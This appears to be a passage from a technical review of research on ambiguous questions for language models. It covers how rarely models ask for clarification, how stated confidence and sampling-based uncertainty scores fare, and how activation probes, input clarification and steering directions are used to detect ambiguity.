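A model can also know both films and still choose the same one each time. Sampling can't distinguish it from a model that knows only one film, though the model that knows both could explain the ambiguity if asked. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for missing the ambiguity in the triplets than in the *Jungle Book* question, because a model can notice that a question doesn't name the general it refers to without knowing about a second general.

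### Answering instead of asking

The models almost never responded to an ambiguous question with a request for clarification. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 19 of 539 questions (3.5%), and none of the other four models had a higher rate. Qwen's rate was 0.7%, and Gemma answered every question.

Goloburda and colleagues present this as uninstructed behaviour, but they prompted the models to reply in one short sentence and to provide "only the answer". Taken literally, those instructions leave little room to ask a question. The one-sentence limit also discourages answering each likely reading in turn, which would be another sensible response. The near-zero rates therefore apply to models told to answer briefly, and may exaggerate how rarely these models would ask in an ordinary chat.

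Other evidence suggests that the prompt isn't the whole explanation. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. They used a more generous rule, counting any reply that contained a clarifying question, even if it also gave an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate on ambiguous questions, but still asked for clarification on only 4.9% of them. It did so on 5.4% of the clear questions, so it wasn't asking more often when questions were ambiguous. Seven of the ten models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions.

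The same models often labeled a question ambiguous when prompted to judge whether it was. GPT-4.1 did so for 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize the ambiguity but don't show it. This is partly right, but GPT-4.1 also labeled about 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, so much of its apparent recognition was a tendency to apply that label when prompted.

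The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie think that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered, instead of using them to find its other readings. For systems that routinely look up documents before answering, a search is the right response to a knowledge gap, but it may make the system less likely to detect that it has searched for the wrong general.

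They attribute the habit to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, since a direct answer looks more helpful than a question when someone is rating a single reply. The models in both studies are fairly old, though the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked questions in ClarifyCodeBench either.

### Stated confidence in newer models

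A model can answer an ambiguous question and still report low confidence afterwards. On the mix of clear and ambiguous questions, stated confidence had the highest PRR of all 16 scores for two models, Qwen-2.5-14B (0.528) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.530). Its lead was clear for Qwen, where the next-best score reached 0.442, but small for Llama, where semantic density had a higher AUROC. Both models answered nearly every ambiguous question, so reviewing the question and answer seems to have revealed uncertainty that hadn't affected the answer.

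Goloburda and colleagues take this to suggest that sufficiently capable models can recognise a missing detail without being told to look for one. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit that explanation. It was the most accurate of the five models on clear questions, and its stated confidence was by far the best score there, but adding ambiguous questions cut that score's PRR from 0.855 to 0.305. Its ability to judge whether it knew a fact evidently didn't extend to noticing that a question was incomplete.

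A smaller test covered two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Their token probabilities aren't available, so the test included only stated confidence and four measures of disagreement among samples. The table gives PRR for stated confidence and one of the disagreement measures.

| Model and score | Clear, one answer | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
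| GPT-5.4, stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4, dissimilarity of samples | 0.690 | 0.269 | 0.397 | 0.317 |
| GPT-5.6, stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 | 0.422 |
| GPT-5.6, dissimilarity of samples | 0.623 | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.182 |

All five scores again did best on clear questions. For GPT-5.6, the number of meaning groups scored −0.029 on questions with several valid answers, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

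Adding ambiguous questions hurt stated confidence much less than it had for GPT-4.1, lowering its PRR by only 0.048 for GPT-5.4 and 0.091 for GPT-5.6. Stated confidence was the best of the five scores for both models in the two tests that included ambiguity, though on clear questions alone, at least two measures of disagreement beat it for each model. It therefore looks like the better choice for a system built on one of these models that has to handle unclear questions as well as hard ones. But two models from one company are limited evidence, and every question called for a short factual answer. A request for a summary or a travel plan can be unclear in several places, and the user couldn't tell from a single percentage which to fix.

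## Detecting ambiguity separately from the risk of error

A single uncertainty score doesn't show whether a system should look something up or ask the user what they meant, so the system needs a separate estimate of whether the request is unclear. Researchers have tried to estimate this from a model's internal activations, from its answers to clarified versions of the question, and from the text of answers that disagree. Some of these estimates clearly beat sampling spread, though the highest figures are probably due in large part to how the researchers built their test questions.

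### Reading ambiguity from activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from these numbers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of each answer on AmbigQA. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict the dataset's ambiguity labels.

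| Predictor of ambiguity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.54 |
| Activations, last layer | 0.71 |
| Activations, layer 15 | 0.73 |

Probes trained on last-layer activations from four other models also scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The activations therefore contain information about ambiguity that the spread of the answers doesn't show, which helps explain why Cole and colleagues (2023) couldn't predict ambiguity from a model's outputs. However, the comparison with semantic entropy favours the probe, because only the probe learned from ambiguity labels.

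### Correcting error predictions for ambiguity

Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimated ambiguity mainly to predict errors better. Uncertainty scores predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions, where a model can vary its answers and still be right. For example, AmbigQA accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as the name for mixing up the letters of a word.

They trained a network to estimate the probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous, then used it in two ways. The first method, routing, has one error predictor for clear questions, $E_u$, and another for ambiguous questions, $E_a$. Both take the uncertainty scores $x$ as input, and the method weights their outputs by $\hat a$:

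$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_u(x) + \hat a\,E_a(x)$$

Suppose the predictor for clear questions gives the answer "Appalachia" an 88% chance of being wrong, and the predictor for ambiguous questions gives it a 27% chance. The formula combines these as log odds, about 2 and −1. If $\hat a$ is 0.7, the result is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, or a 48% chance of an error. If a true label replaces the estimate, $\hat a$ is 0 or 1 and the result comes from only one predictor.

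The other method adjusts the error score $e$ of a single error predictor. The system rejects answers in order of $R = e + \lambda \hat a$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets how much ambiguity counts.

The table gives PRR for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset and scores used | No ambiguity label | Routing, predicted | Routing, true | Adjusting, predicted | Adjusting, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.537 |
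| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.508 | 0.446 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 | 0.761 | 0.671 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 | 0.569 | 0.197 |

Predicted labels often helped more than true ones, which is odd if the benefit comes from knowing which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't easily explain the last row, where true labels had no effect on the PRR of iterative prompting on TriviaQA, while predicted labels nearly tripled it.

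More likely, the ambiguity network also detects signs of error. Results for the clear AmbigQA questions alone support this. These questions all have the same true label, so true labels can't improve the ranking, and semantic entropy's PRR stayed at 0.538, but predicted labels raised it to 0.594. Some questions labelled clear may be ambiguous, but probably too few to account for all the gains.

The columns with true labels therefore better show what ambiguity itself contributes. On AmbigQA, routing with true labels added 0.050 to the PRR of semantic entropy and 0.020 to that of the six scores combined. For Llama-3.1-8B, the PRR of the combined scores rose from 0.632 to 0.651 with true labels, but only to 0.633 with predicted ones. These improvements are small and may be slightly overstated, because the study chose its settings on the same questions it used to report results.

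The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful. A language model assigned them, and the accuracies in the paper imply that it marked about 48% of the questions as underspecified, although the paper puts the share of ambiguous questions in the dataset at roughly 16%.

The largest gains came from a small set of contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. True labels raised the PRR of the combined scores from 0.499 to 0.967. But the grading accepts either "yes" or "no" for these questions, so labeling a question as contested also reveals that the answer will count as right.

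### Answering clarified versions of the question

The older formula for splitting uncertainty compares many parameter settings, which is impractical for a large model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, kept the parameters fixed and varied the question. A language model writes several clarifications $C$ of the question $X$. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" means the US. The model under test then answers each clarified version several times, and the system averages the resulting answer distributions. The entropy of the average has two parts:

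$$H\big(q(Y \mid X)\big) = I(Y;C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(q(Y \mid X, C))\big]$$

The first term measures how much the answers differ between versions, which the method attributes to ambiguity. The second measures the average spread of answers within a version, which the method attributes to a knowledge gap. The formula looks like the older one with clarifications in place of parameters, but the older formula's disagreement term represented missing knowledge.

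This can distinguish the two models that gave the same three probabilities in the Fallout example. One was uncertain what "new" meant, and the other was uncertain which game is the latest. The table adds a third model, which is certain of one answer under each reading. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Clarifications | Total entropy | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
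| Certain of the answer to each reading | Latest release 0.7, just bought 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Unsure of the meaning and the facts | Latest release 0.7, just bought 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Sure of the meaning, unsure of the facts | Latest release only | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the answers to the two readings have entropies of 0.50 and 1.03, so the spread within versions is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 1.03 = 0.66. Subtracting this from the total of 0.87 leaves 0.21 for ambiguity.

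Hou and colleagues tested the ambiguity term with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA. They also built AmbigInst, a set of instructions with deliberately obvious ambiguities.

| Score | AUROC, AmbigQA | AUROC, AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model about ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.671 | not tested |
| Clarifications from a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
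| Clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

A deployed system couldn't match the last row, because that row uses the dataset's list of readings, which already reveals which questions have more than one. The clarifications generated for AmbigQA also benefited from similar questions, since GPT-4 saw 16 as examples and the Llama model was trained on the dataset. Still, the score of 0.717 is far above semantic entropy's and close to the activation classifiers', and it required no access to the model's internals.

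The method can only find readings that the clarifying model generates. If its clarifications cover only one film of *The Jungle Book*, the ambiguity term is 0 for the question about who voiced the snake. Chen and colleagues avoid relying on a model's reading of the question by making small mechanical edits to it. Their rules replace a word with a synonym or "who" with "which person". They then measure how much the answers vary across the edited versions.

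On AmbigQA questions with a passage attached, these edits gave AUROCs of 0.630, 0.501 and 0.516 for three models, so they clearly helped with only one. They worked better on questions about images, where AUROCs ranged from 0.748 to 0.790 on one dataset. A model that is guessing may also change its answer after a small edit, so this method doesn't obviously separate ambiguity from a knowledge gap.

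Clarification also has trouble with questions that have several valid answers. Clarifying a request to name a desert animal doesn't change it, so all the variation between camels and foxes appears within each clarified version and looks like missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their second term measures a knowledge gap only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. The formula therefore separates out ambiguity but combines all other sources of uncertainty in that term.

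### Reading the answers for the source of disagreement

Scores based on spread discard most of what the answers contain. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) had a second model read the answers. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, adding that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July. These added details, unlike the names alone, show that the answers differ because "in 1920" is ambiguous, not because the model lacks the facts.

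The system samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions whose answers have high entropy. The second model then judges whether the answers disagree because of ambiguity in the question, a knowledge gap or both. Its prompt presents the answers as the thoughts of someone called Tom, because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

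Nan and colleagues had no true labels for the source of a model's uncertainty, and they considered AmbigQA's ambiguity labels too subjective. They therefore clarified each question, sampled ten new answers, and measured how much the entropy fell. If the second model's diagnosis is right, entropy should fall mostly on the questions it called ambiguous.

| Diagnosis | AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 |
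|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question ambiguity | 37.1% | 42.1% | 67.1% | 27.7% |
| Both | 28.1% | 32.3% | 53.8% | 23.8% |
| Knowledge gap | 24.3% | 30.2% | 51.7% | 23.7% |

The order was as predicted in all four columns, and again when Llama3-8B diagnosed its own answers. But entropy fell by at least 23.7% even for supposed knowledge gaps, which a clarification shouldn't fix. The clarifications may have revealed facts, or the second model may have mislabelled many questions. Some of the fall is also expected without clarification, because the study picked questions whose first ten answers happened to vary a lot, and ten new answers would usually vary less. The differences between rows are therefore better evidence than the falls, but on OpenBookQA with GPT-3.5 the difference is only 4 percentage points.

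For knowledge gaps, the second model also identifies the missing fact, and the system searches the web for it. With the retrieved passage in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on its high-entropy physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, while Llama3-8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The baseline used no passage, so these results don't show whether searching for the missing fact helps more than searching for the original question.

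The diagnosis has no category for questions with several valid answers. It also can't help when all ten answers agree, because those questions never reach the second model. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* proposes a category that Nan and colleagues also leave out, the randomness that sampling introduces.

### Near-perfect scores and surface wording

Some activation classifiers have scored much higher than 0.73. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had GPT-4o make vague versions of clear medical exam questions by leaving out clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with general ones, or introducing mild contradictions. They then applied a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered. Across four open models and three test sets, the probe separated vague questions from clear ones with AUROCs of 0.887 to nearly 1.000,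 compared with 0.445 to 0.619 for semantic entropy. It needed only 960 training questions and added hardly any time.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported similar success on AmbigQA in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. Their probes were 91% to 95% accurate, and they found that even a single neuron, meaning one number in the list of activations, could carry a strong signal.

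Such classifiers may have learned to recognise wording instead of ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this objection to the neuron study because it compares original questions with versions edited to remove the ambiguity. Such edits tend to add names, dates and qualifiers, so a classifier could do well by detecting the extra detail. They also point out that the signal is strongest in early layers, which mostly represent words.

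The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this objection. The probe that compared original with edited questions was 91% accurate, while the one that compared original questions with one another had an AUROC of 0.73. Wording probably explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the studies also used different activations.

The medical study has the same weakness in a stronger form, since GPT-4o wrote every vague question and none of the clear ones. A probe could be detecting GPT-4o's style or the shorter length of the vague questions, rather than ambiguity. The probes kept AUROCs of at least 0.86 when Liu and colleagues trained them on one set of exam questions and tested them on another. But the vague questions in both sets came from the same kind of rewriting, so this doesn't rule out a stylistic cue.

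A text-only baseline can measure how well a classifier does from the wording alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier given features of the prompt, such as its length, subject and keywords. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied unanswerable questions, which overlap with ambiguous ones but aren't the same. In one dataset, a classifier that only counted words separated unknowable questions, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.94. The answerable questions came from factual quizzes, so the two groups were worded differently.

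Minimal pairs, which are nearly identical examples with opposite labels, remove most of these cues. One dataset pairs maths problems with slightly edited versions that are unanswerable. Another pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer and with one that doesn't. The word-counting classifier's AUROC was 0.24 on the maths problems and 0.48 on the questions with passages. The 0.24 is probably so low because a test problem's near-twin in the training data has the opposite label. Probes on activations did far better on both sets, and their AUROCs averaged 0.94 to 0.98 over the datasets in the study. This is good evidence that activations can represent that information is missing, and not just the wording typical of such questions.

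The best test of an ambiguity probe would therefore combine minimal pairs with a text-only baseline. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used only original questions, which avoids the cues that editing introduces, but some topics may still be ambiguous more often than others. Their comparison had no text-only classifier, so part of the 0.73 may come from recognising topics such as television seasons. Recognising such topics could still help a system decide when to ask for clarification, but it wouldn't mean that the model had detected a second reading. A convincing test would also include clear questions with several valid answers, which none of these studies tested separately.

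### An ambiguity direction

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used pairs of ambiguous sentences and rewrites that resolve the ambiguity. For each pair, they subtracted the activations $h$ of the clear sentence from those of the ambiguous one, then averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(x_i^{\text{amb}}) - h(x_i^{\text{clear}})\Big)$$

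The result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it to a model's activations while the model runs, which is called steering, should make the model more inclined to judge a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak overall, though stronger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. Steering can also make a model see ambiguity where there is none. One model had correctly judged a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama" to be unambiguous, but after steering it described the phrase as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

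Nikas and colleagues then fine-tuned models with a method called DART, which penalises changes to activations outside a small set of ambiguity directions. The table shows calibration error for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, measured with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on groups.

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
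| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Using the ambiguity directions lowered the error by a further 0.037, while a second measure, of how useful the confidence scores are for decisions, barely changed (0.778 against 0.777). Nikas and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that the directions represent ambiguity itself, and they didn't compare them with directions for difficulty or general uncertainty. They also didn't use the directions to classify AmbigQA questions, so better calibration on those questions isn't evidence of better ambiguity detection.

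### Asking when the classifier finds ambiguity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their probe improves answers. When it flagged a vague medical question, they replaced the question with its clear original, as if a user had supplied every missing detail. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points across models and datasets. But all the questions in this test were vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done at least as well. The result shows how much the missing details help, but the test couldn't measure whether the probe would spare users unnecessary questions.

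Kamiński and colleagues ran a harder test with 423 conversations in which a simulated user revealed the requirements of a task one at a time. Some conversations specified everything early, so the system couldn't succeed just by waiting. The model asked a question when a probe judged that information was still missing. Information was in fact missing in 74% to 88% of these cases, compared with 54% to 58% when questions were asked at random. But a classifier that counted the words in the user's messages detected missing information just as well.

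The questions also didn't reliably improve the final answers compared with letting the model respond normally. Perfect detection would have raised the success rate at most 0.08 above the probe's. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is how models use the clarifications they receive.
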